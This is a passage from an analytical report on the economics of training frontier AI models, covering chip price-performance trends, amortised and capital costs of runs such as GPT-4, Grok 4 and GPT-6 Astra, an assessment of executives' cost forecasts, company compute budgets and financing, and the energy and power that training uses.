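price per FLOP = hardware price ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds in service)

The hardware price excludes electricity and can mean the price of the chip alone or of the chip plus its share of the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates chip sales, cites a breakdown in which a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the chips inside it. Nvidia also takes in roughly 20 cents from networking equipment for every dollar of its computing hardware sales.

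A chip's seconds in service depend on how quickly the company writes it off. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, but its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) assumed two. Assuming six years instead of two cuts the price per FLOP by a factor of three, even though the price of the chip is the same.

Utilisation in training can range from 20% to 70%, according to the same 2023 report. A fall from 40% to 30% makes a run a third more expensive, which cancels about nine months of progress at the current rate. Newer chips are harder to use fully, because their speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data from memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth rose by 32.5% a year.

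### Number formats

Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Arithmetic with fewer bits takes less circuitry and memory, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. But fewer bits also mean coarser rounding, which reduces accuracy, so developers often train in a more precise format than the fastest one their chips offer.

Switching from 16 to 8 bits can halve the dollar cost of a run without changing its training compute, since Epoch AI counts FLOP the same way in either format. A later switch to 4 bits could halve the cost again. These are one-off gains, and a forecaster who builds them into an annual rate assumes that developers can keep halving the number of bits.

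The 16-bit speed that Nvidia lists for the H100, 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second, applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which at least two of every four values are zero. Ordinary training gets half that speed. If you compare the sparse H100 figure with the non-sparse A100 figure, the H100 looks 6.3 times as fast, when the real ratio is 3.2.

### One run on three chips

The table below shows the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run on three generations of Nvidia chips, assuming 40% utilisation and a four-year write-off in equal instalments. The amortised costs cover only hardware, not electricity.

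| | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per chip | $12,000 | $30,000 | $37,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP per second) | 3.12×10^14 | 9.89×10^14 | 2.5×10^15 |
| Chip-hours needed | 223 million | 70 million | 28 million |
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | 103,000 | 32,500 | 12,900 |
| Capital cost of those chips | $1.24 billion | $975 million | $476 million |
| Amortised chip cost, 16-bit | $76 million | $60 million | $29 million |
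| Amortised chip cost, 8-bit | No suitable format | $30 million | $15 million |
| Amortised cost at server prices, 16-bit | $159 million | $70 million | $37 million |

The speeds come from Nvidia's A100 and H100 datasheets and from SemiAnalysis. The chip prices are based on Epoch AI's estimates, with $12,000 for an A100 (from its sales table), $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, and $37,000 for a GB200, which is near the middle of its $33,000–42,000 range. Epoch AI's range for the A100 is $10,000 to $15,000, which would put the cost of the 16-bit run anywhere between $64 million and $95 million.

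The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but cost 2.5 times as much, so it cut the cost of the run by only about a fifth. The GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and cost less than 25% more, so it halved the cost of the run.

The step from the A100 to the H100 looks much better at server prices, making the run 56% cheaper. Nvidia launched its eight-GPU A100 server in 2020 at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. H100 servers cost roughly $35,000 per GPU, and full GB200 racks cost $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Much of the difference between the server and bare-GPU results arises because the A100 server price is a 2020 list price, before any bulk discount, while the bare A100 price is the $12,000 that buyers paid two or three years later.

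The 8-bit row is a best case because it assumes that every operation moves to 8 bits and that utilisation stays at 40%. If only three-quarters of the operations moved, the GB200 run would cost $18 million. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so a company that moved from 16-bit training on A100s to 8-bit training on GB200s could cut its chip cost by a factor of five. On the GB200, switching from 16 to 8 bits would by itself halve the run's chip cost. In 4 bits the GB200 figure would fall to about $7 million, if a model could tolerate the rounding throughout its training.

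### How researchers have measured the rate

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, merged two existing lists into a dataset of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted an exponential trend in which peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Each GPU model counted equally, whether or not anyone used it to train AI.

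Computing power per dollar grew faster among the 26 GPUs in the dataset that AI researchers had used, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that this was partly because laboratories had started buying better chips. They preferred the doubling time of about 2.5 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues instead studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, using launch prices not adjusted for inflation. They found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year. The 16-bit rate includes a one-off jump. Nvidia had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so they used 32-bit speeds for the older chips, and they credit the new circuits with roughly a tenfold gain in speed. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years amounts to about 14% a year by itself.

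Epoch AI's current estimate weights chips by how much buyers spend on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips. A trend fitted to the 12 quarters gives the dashboard's figure of 49% growth a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

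| Source | Chips | Format | Annual growth factor | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit | 1.40 | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 1.41 | 2.0 |
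| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 1.49 | 1.7 |

None of these rates is close to "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, under which GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, or 1.9 times as fast every year. The law leaves out price, which matters a good deal because launch prices grew 15% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, while 16-bit speed per chip grew 62%. They also object that the law mixes number formats, comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones.

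Epoch AI's measure multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast in half the bits has the same score. This is sensible for comparing hardware, but the 1.49 figure therefore leaves out what developers save by changing formats. If a developer moved from 16 to 8 bits, a hundredfold increase in compute over three years would cost about 15 times as much instead of 30.

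There is also an error in the other direction. Epoch AI's figures give the GB300 about a third more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. But according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the two chips run at the same speed in 8 and 16 bits, and the GB300 is faster only in 4 bits. Since the GB300 costs more, it offers less peak speed per dollar for 16-bit training. It also accounted for more than half of all chip spending in the last quarter of 2025. Refitting Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers the growth estimate from 49% to about 40% a year.

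The rate is also slightly lower for a forecast that isn't adjusted for inflation, at 45% a year according to Epoch AI. An annual multiplier of 1.4 to 1.5 seems defensible for a company that doesn't change number formats. Over three years that is a gain of 2.7 to 3.4 times, a small range compared with the uncertainty about compute.

### Why a smooth rate misleads for single models

Computing power per dollar rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 47% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025.

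Most of the improvement comes from new chips because old ones don't get much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, about 7% a year. Average price-performance dipped slightly in mid-2023, as Nvidia's expensive H100s took a larger share of spending from cheaper chips such as Google's.

A forecaster who knew the 49% rate in early 2023 would have expected a dollar to buy 65% more computing power by the second quarter of 2024, 15 months later. It bought only about 6% more, so the forecast cost of a given run would have been too low by a factor of 1.5. Over the following 18 months, a cost forecast using the same rate would have been too high by a factor of 1.3.

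The errors partly cancel over longer periods. From the first quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025, performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.5. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's older growth rate of 1.33 times a year would have predicted a factor of 2.2. That is a good forecast, given that the rate was based on 32-bit speeds and mostly on GPUs that nobody uses to train large models.

A frontier model, however, is usually trained on one generation of chips, so its developer gets all of a new generation's improvement at once or none of it. Between the releases of GPT-4 (reportedly trained on A100s) and GPT-4.5 (probably on H100s), the 49% rate implies a 2.2-fold gain in price-performance. The gain was 1.3-fold at the chip prices in the table and 2.3-fold at server prices. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which uses Blackwell chips, the rate implies a 1.8-fold gain, compared with 2.1-fold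 at chip prices. A forecaster could do better by considering which chips the next model will use, since Nvidia announces new generations well before developers train on them.

### What companies actually pay

Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to produce. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, the Blackwell GPU used in the GB200. Epoch AI says Nvidia's realised margins are probably lower than this chip-level estimate, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems. SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85%.

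Price-performance depends on Nvidia's market power as well as its engineering. At an 80% margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000. At a 60% margin, it would sell for $16,000, doubling price-performance without any technical progress. At the recent rate of improvement, a doubling takes 1.7 years. Higher memory prices would lower price-performance. Memory makes up $2,900 of the B200's production cost, so if its price doubled and Nvidia kept its 80% margin, the chip would sell for about $14,500 more.

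Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips, called TPUs. It buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which Epoch AI estimates earns about 60% on them. The TPU v6e costs Google around $4,100 and offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. This somewhat overstates Google's advantage, because the v6e is a low-cost chip that Epoch AI groups with those meant for inference. The TPU v5p, which Google built for training, costs about $6,000 and offers roughly twice the H100's performance per dollar.

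On the assumptions in the table, the 10^26 FLOP run would use up about $26 million of v5p chips, compared with $60 million of H100s. The v5p figure leaves out what Google spends on designing the chips. Anthropic pays more than this when it rents TPUs from Google, because Google adds a margin. If that margin were 40%, as Epoch AI assumed for cloud providers in 2023, the $26 million would become $43 million.

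Rental prices can also move against the trend. The investor Tunguz reports that the spot price of a B200 on the Ornn Compute Price Index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A B200 is about a tenth slower than a GB200, so the same run would take about 31 million chip-hours, and its cloud rental price would have risen from $71 million to $151 million. The price gap Tunguz gives between the B200 and the older H200 implies that H200 rents also rose by about half, even though older chips steadily lose value under most amortisation schedules.

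The index tracks short-term rentals, but large developers usually own their chips or rent them on long contracts. A company with a multi-year contract at the March price would have kept paying $2.31. Two developers could therefore have started identical runs on the same day in April, with one paying more than twice as much as the other.

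## Predicted and actual dollar costs

Under the dollar rule, training costs rise tenfold with each generation of models. Testing it requires knowing what at least two training runs cost, and developers rarely publish even one figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million to train, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Most other dollar figures are estimates by outsiders, and many come from a single cost model.

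### How to price a run from outside

Cottier and colleagues built that model using 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip. They applied it to 41 AI models in the final version of their paper. Their earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covered up to 45 AI models and found the same growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

Their main approach estimates amortised cost in two steps:

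value per chip at the start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip's release)

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32 + electricity

The 0.14 is the yearly improvement in GPU price-performance, in powers of ten. It corresponds to a chip losing value at an initial rate of 32% a year. The purchase price includes the chip's share of the server and another 23% for the network connecting the servers.

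The formula roughly reproduces the paper's $40 million estimate for GPT-4. An A100 cost about $25,000 as part of a server, or $31,000 with its share of the network. The run probably began two years after the chip's release, when its value under the formula was $16,000. Multiplying this by 6,200 chip-years and the annual depreciation rate of 0.32 gives $32 million. Electricity and a slightly longer run would make up most of the difference.

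The second approach, based on cloud rental prices, gives almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year. The third covers the whole development budget of four models. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the amortised hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

AI chips make up 44% of the average run's amortised cost. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%.

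The cost model is weakest for Google's chips. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost as the geometric mean of a low estimate, based on production cost, and a high one, based on comparable GPUs. For the TPU v4, these were about $2,200 and $12,100. Without the AI models that depend on these estimates, training costs grew by a factor of about 3.0 a year instead of 2.4.

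### The tenfold rule against the estimates

Epoch AI's table of amortised costs, in 2023 dollars, covers the GPT series up to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues' formula can extend it to GPT-6 Astra. At full-rack prices with networking, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs cost about $5.7 billion. Including electricity, using them for 90 days would cost around $480 million, and using them for 165 days would cost around $880 million.

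| Step | Estimated amortised cost | Growth | Tenfold rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | $4,000 to $2 million | 500 times | 10 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | $2 million to $40 million | 20 times | 10 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (two generations) | $40 million to $480–880 million | 12–22 times | 100 times |

The rule's predicted cost was far too low for GPT-3, within a factor of two for GPT-4, and at least four times too high for GPT-6. A multiplier fitted to the first two steps would have been even less accurate for the third, since costs rose by an average factor of 100 in each of those two steps.

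The annual trend predicted costs better than per-generation multipliers did. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's $40 million and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion in amortised terms by the start of 2027. Their interval for annual growth, 2.0 to 2.9 times, gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion. A few weeks before that date, the highest estimates are $500 million for Grok 4 and $480–880 million for Astra. The forecast looks somewhat high, but by no more than a factor of about two.

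### Why the growth rate rose to 3.5

Epoch AI's researchers have published several growth rates for training costs, and they don't form a neat sequence.

| Date of estimate | Models covered | Annual growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | 124 systems, 2009–2022 | 3.1 |
| January 2023 | 25 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 1.6 |
| April 2024 | Largest models, from compute and efficiency trends | About 3 |
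| June 2024 | Up to 45 frontier models since 2016 | 2.4 |
| November 2026 | Not specified for costs | 3.5 |

The first two rows come from Cottier's earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The low growth rate for large-scale systems is largely due to AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, which were unusually expensive for 2017 and so reduce the measured growth in cost from them to later models. Extrapolating at that rate gave a predicted cost of $80 million for a large-scale system by the start of 2030. GPT-4, released six weeks after the study, cost half that much.

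Cottier adjusted his forecast partly by intuition rather than relying on the fitted line. His best guess for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million is close to that guess, at about 30% higher.

Epoch AI doesn't explain on its dashboard why the figure rose from 2.4 to 3.5, and its table of training costs still uses 2.4. Two differences probably explain most of the rise.

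Estimates of annual cost growth differ partly because of the method used. In April 2024, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute grew fourfold and efficiency improved 1.3-fold (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Two months later, Cottier and colleagues estimated the costs of individual training runs and found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Dividing compute growth by efficiency improvement with the November 2026 figures gives 3.4. By that method, the rate has risen only from 3.1 to 3.4, mainly because Epoch AI now estimates faster compute growth.

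The measured growth rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's table includes OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and cost an estimated $4 million in 2019. The highest cost grew 2.4 times a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4. GPT-3 came out five months after OpenAI Five and cost half as much, so the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 3.0 times a year. A trend fitted to language models since 2020 will be steeper than one that includes the expensive game-playing systems, even if cost growth has not accelerated.

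Long-range forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. Meyer's article included an Epoch AI projection of $140 billion in hardware costs for the most expensive model by 2030, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". If the amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's level, it would be only about $15 billion at the start of 2030.

So far the evidence doesn't favour the higher growth rate. Starting from GPT-4's cost, growth of 2.4 times a year predicts $305 million by Grok 4's release, and growth of 3.5 times a year predicts $730 million. Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million is about midway between the two. By Astra's release, the predictions are $830 million and $3.1 billion, and Astra's estimated cost is at or below the lower prediction. An undisclosed run could change this, but it would have to cost several times as much as Astra.

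### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei has made some of the boldest dated forecasts. In August 2023, according to Meyer, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In April 2024 he expected companies to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years. On Lex Fridman's podcast that November, he predicted runs above $10 billion in 2026, a year later than he had suggested in August 2023, and spoke of ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

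A company's accounts can rule out some of these costs even when nobody outside the company knows what a run cost. A run can't cost more than everything its developer spent on compute while it was under way. This limit applies to amortised cost and rental price but not to capital cost, because a company can rent a cluster for a few months for far less than its owner paid for it.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so that limit is too loose to rule out a $1 billion training run. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is more informative. Using Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and run length, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the rental cost is $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a midpoint of about $390 million, so a billion-dollar run in 2024 is possible but unlikely.

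The limit for 2025 is much tighter. A $10 billion run would have cost more than the $9 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in the whole year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Google doesn't publish a comparable figure, but in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Anthropic's accounts again leave almost no room for a $10 billion training run in 2026. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, ahead of selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense totaled $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, including the cost of serving customers, so a $10 billion run could not have fitted into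 those six months.

OpenAI's limit is higher. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, which is enough to cover a $10 billion run. But the amortised cost of Astra, its largest run, was probably less than a tenth of that.

Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, also sets a rough ceiling on the amortised cost of a training run for the whole industry. It has the computing power of about 600,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would cost around $34 billion with networking. A cluster of that size loses about $2.7 billion of its value in 90 days by Cottier and colleagues' formula, so a single run would have to occupy all of it for eleven months to reach $10 billion in amortised cost.

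The forecasts look much more accurate for capital cost. GPT-4.5's cluster would have cost about $2.7 billion at H100 server prices with networking. If xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 to 165 days, its cluster would have cost $4 billion to $7 billion.

| Forecast | Largest run with an estimate | Forecast ÷ amortised cost or rental price | Forecast ÷ capital cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
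| $1 billion in 2024 | GPT-4.5 | 2.6 (rental) | 0.4 |
| $10 billion in 2025 | Grok 4 | 20 (amortised) | 1.4–2.5 |
| $10 billion in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11–21 (amortised) | 1.8 |

All three forecasts are within about a factor of three of the capital cost, the same tolerance Amodei once gave for what models cost at the time. But the two $10 billion forecasts are more than ten times the amortised cost.

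Scoring him only on capital cost would be too generous. Cottier and colleagues took his 2024 remark about money spent on a single run to mean amortised cost, which is the natural reading. If he had meant capital cost, his first forecast would hardly have been a forecast, since GPT-4's cluster had already cost $800 million.

Amodei's prediction about $100 billion clusters is harder to score because he was talking about ambitions. The ambition existed before he mentioned it, since Microsoft was reported by April 2024 to be considering a $100 billion data centre project with OpenAI. The clusters themselves will probably be built a little late, if they are built at all. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would cost about $84 billion at current Blackwell prices.

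Some recent contracts are larger, but their totals are not the cost of a single cluster. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on computing capacity from Amazon. Anthropic will use the capacity to run its models as well as train them.

### How little of a budget goes to the final run

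Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024, a figure often mistaken for the cost of OpenAI's models. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years would bring the total to $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

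The final runs of released models took only a small part of this R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 accounts for about 8% at the midpoint of its estimated rental price. Epoch AI also gives compute ranges for the other models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and early reasoning models. At around $2 per H100-hour, these add perhaps $60 million at their midpoints. Together, the final runs account for roughly 9% of R&D compute, or about a third if every estimate is at the top of its range.

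The rest went to experiments, failed or unreleased models and preparation for later ones. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 11 times as much as these final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a company's annual budget includes work on models it will release much later. But a forecaster who multiplies the cost of a final run by four will probably underestimate what a leading company spends on R&D compute.

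Anthropic also spends much of its compute on R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that, by the company's estimate, less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Press reports used by Epoch AI imply that R&D took about 60% of compute spending in 2025.

The Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. That figure is the cost of renting chips for the final run, based on 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. In its technical report, DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data, but many people took the figure as the price of building a frontier model.

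The $5.6 million also leaves out staff pay and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $88 million at H100 server prices with networking, sixteen times the $5.6 million. GPT-4's final run is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek-V3 than OpenAI's $5 billion, which is 900 times as much. At the same $2 an hour, GPT-4's run would have cost about $108 million, or 19 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Part of that difference comes from DeepSeek's newer generation of chips.

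### Whether budgets are steadier than single runs

The cost of the next run depends on decisions a company can change at short notice. In Epoch AI's table, the estimated amortised cost of xAI's models rose from $30 million for Grok-2 to $500 million for Grok 4 in eleven months. Google's fell from $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra to $8 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in about ten weeks.

Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year, rising from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's filed accounts for the first half of 2026 show a 3.8-fold increase over the same period of 2025, close to the longer trend.

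Growth is less regular over shorter periods. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The bill tripled in the six months from the first quarter to the third, a rate that would increase spending almost ninefold in a year.

Part of this jump came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic reports buying $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If it costs twice as much, and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, the bill at contract prices would have grown by about a third between the two quarters instead of by three-quarters.

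Even the companies seem to have trouble predicting their budgets. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them that year. If OpenAI's share was about $50 billion, Anthropic expected to spend around $15 billion. Anthropic had spent almost $19 billion by the end of September.

Long-term commitments are even less suitable as a measure of current costs. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, which Rijo describes as covering the next two decades. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully, because other companies had bought most of the hardware it used. The $482 million therefore doesn't measure the capital cost of Anthropic's training clusters.

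A budget can still give a rough forecast of a single run:

cost of the run ≈ compute budget × R&D share × share of R&D used by the run

OpenAI's commitment for 2026 was about $50 billion. If 44% of its compute serves customers, $28 billion is left for R&D. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of R&D compute in 2024, and applying the same share to 2026 gives a forecast rental price of $2.2 billion for a training run. At the spot prices of spring 2026, $2.31 to $4.95 per GPU-hour, Astra would have cost between $500 million (90 days at the lower price) and $2 billion (165 days at the higher price). The forecast is slightly above that range, but closer to it than a tenfold increase per generation, which would put Astra's rental price at about $8 billion if GPT-4's was around $80 million, twice its amortised cost.

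Most of the error probably comes from assuming that a company spends 8% of its total on its largest run. Total spending is steadier than the cost of single runs, but that share can change as easily as the cost of the largest run.

### When the money might run out

People have been predicting for years that training will become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the compute trend from OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the same name and concluded that costs would soon break it.

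If compute grows by a factor of 11.5 a year, as in that trend, and price-performance by a factor of 1.33, costs grow by a factor of 8.6 a year. Starting from GPT-3's $2 million in 2020, the amortised cost of the largest run would have reached $233 billion by late 2025, or 1% of US economic output in 2021. Two years later it would equal all of that output. The largest known run of 2025 cost an estimated $500 million, almost 500 times less than the projected $233 billion.

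Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. In his 2023 study, Cottier cited their report to support the view that spending growth would slow greatly during the 2020s. That view has held up less well, because the cost of the most expensive language model training run has still grown about threefold a year since GPT-3.

Slower growth only delays when costs reach the limit. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could theoretically exceed US economic output around the mid-2030s. Tripling GPT-4's cost every year gives roughly the same date. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that a training run would reach the $233 billion mark in 2032 by simple extrapolation, or in 2040 by Cottier's best guess. Starting from Grok 4's estimated cost, a run would reach that mark in mid-2032 if costs grew 2.4 times a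 year, or in mid-2030 if they grew 3.5 times a year.

Company budgets will reach that level much sooner if they keep growing at current rates. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate grows fourfold a year, it would pass $233 billion in late 2027. OpenAI's spending would reach the same level at about the same time if it grows threefold a year from $50 billion in 2026. So total spending has to grow more slowly, or revenue has to rise enough to support it, well before the cost of a single run becomes a problem.

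Anthropic's revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep up with its compute spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than the long-run growth of its compute spending. But revenue growth was down from 144% in the previous quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

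Lenders have also financed hardware long before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

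The loan terms suggest that investors were more cautious than the total implies. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backs $30 billion of the chip debt and would cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that backing. They charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt, partly because they would also be last in line for repayment.

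The suppliers' own finances limit how much debt they can guarantee. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on their savings to keep expanding, even before guaranteeing anyone else's debt.

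## Energy and electrical power

Electricity is a small part of a training run's cost, but a company can't run more chips than it can power. Forecasts of electricity use involve two quantities that are easy to confuse. Energy is the total electricity a run uses, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh). Power is the rate at which the run uses it, in megawatts (MW). A run that draws 100 MW for ten days uses 24 GWh, the same as a run that draws 10 MW for a hundred days, but it needs a grid connection ten times as large.

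Two formulas connect these quantities to training compute:

energy = training compute ÷ (operations per joule × utilisation) × facility overhead

average power = energy ÷ duration

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's operations per joule are its peak speed divided by its rated power. An H100 performs up to 9.89×10^14 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4×10^12 per joule. Low utilisation wastes energy because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power. Facility overhead is the power used by the rest of the data centre.

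For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that servers and networking bring the power to 2.03 times that of the GPUs alone, and that cooling and power conversion add another 20%. It also assumes that a run draws about three-quarters of peak power on average. Multiplying these gives an overhead of 1.83. Epoch AI starts from an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which replaces the first half of the energy formula:

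246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 1.83 ≈ 310 GWh

For GPT-4, with the compute estimate and hardware reports used earlier, the formulas give

(2.1×10^25) ÷ (7.8×10^11 × 0.33) × 1.83 ≈ 1.5×10^14 joules, or 41 GWh

41 GWh ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 19 MW

The table uses the same overhead for all three models. The utilisation and chip counts for GPT-3 (10,000 chips) and Grok 4 (100,000 chips) are assumptions.

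| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14×10^23 | 2.1×10^25 | 3.5×10^26 |
| Chip | V100 | A100 | H100 |
| Peak operations per joule | 4.2×10^11 | 7.8×10^11 | 1.4×10^12 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Energy | 1.9 GWh | 41 GWh | 310 GWh |
| Duration | 14.5 days | 90 days | 102 days |
| Average power | 5.5 MW | 19 MW | 127 MW |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew 67-fold but energy only 22-fold, because the newer chips did more work per joule and spent less time idle. Power grew 3.5-fold because the run lasted six times as long. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 14.5 days, it would have needed about 119 MW. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, energy grew 7.5-fold and power grew nearly as much, 6.6-fold, because the run was only slightly longer.

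These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates GPT-3's peak power at 4.8 MW, which is below the average power in the table, so an overhead of 1.83 is probably too high for that cluster. At three-quarters of that peak for 14.5 days, the cluster would have used about 1.3 GWh. The energy figure for Grok 4 could be too low. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI wrote for the American electricity research institute EPRI, xAI trained the earlier Grok-3 on at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days. That comes to 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

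### How fast chips become more efficient

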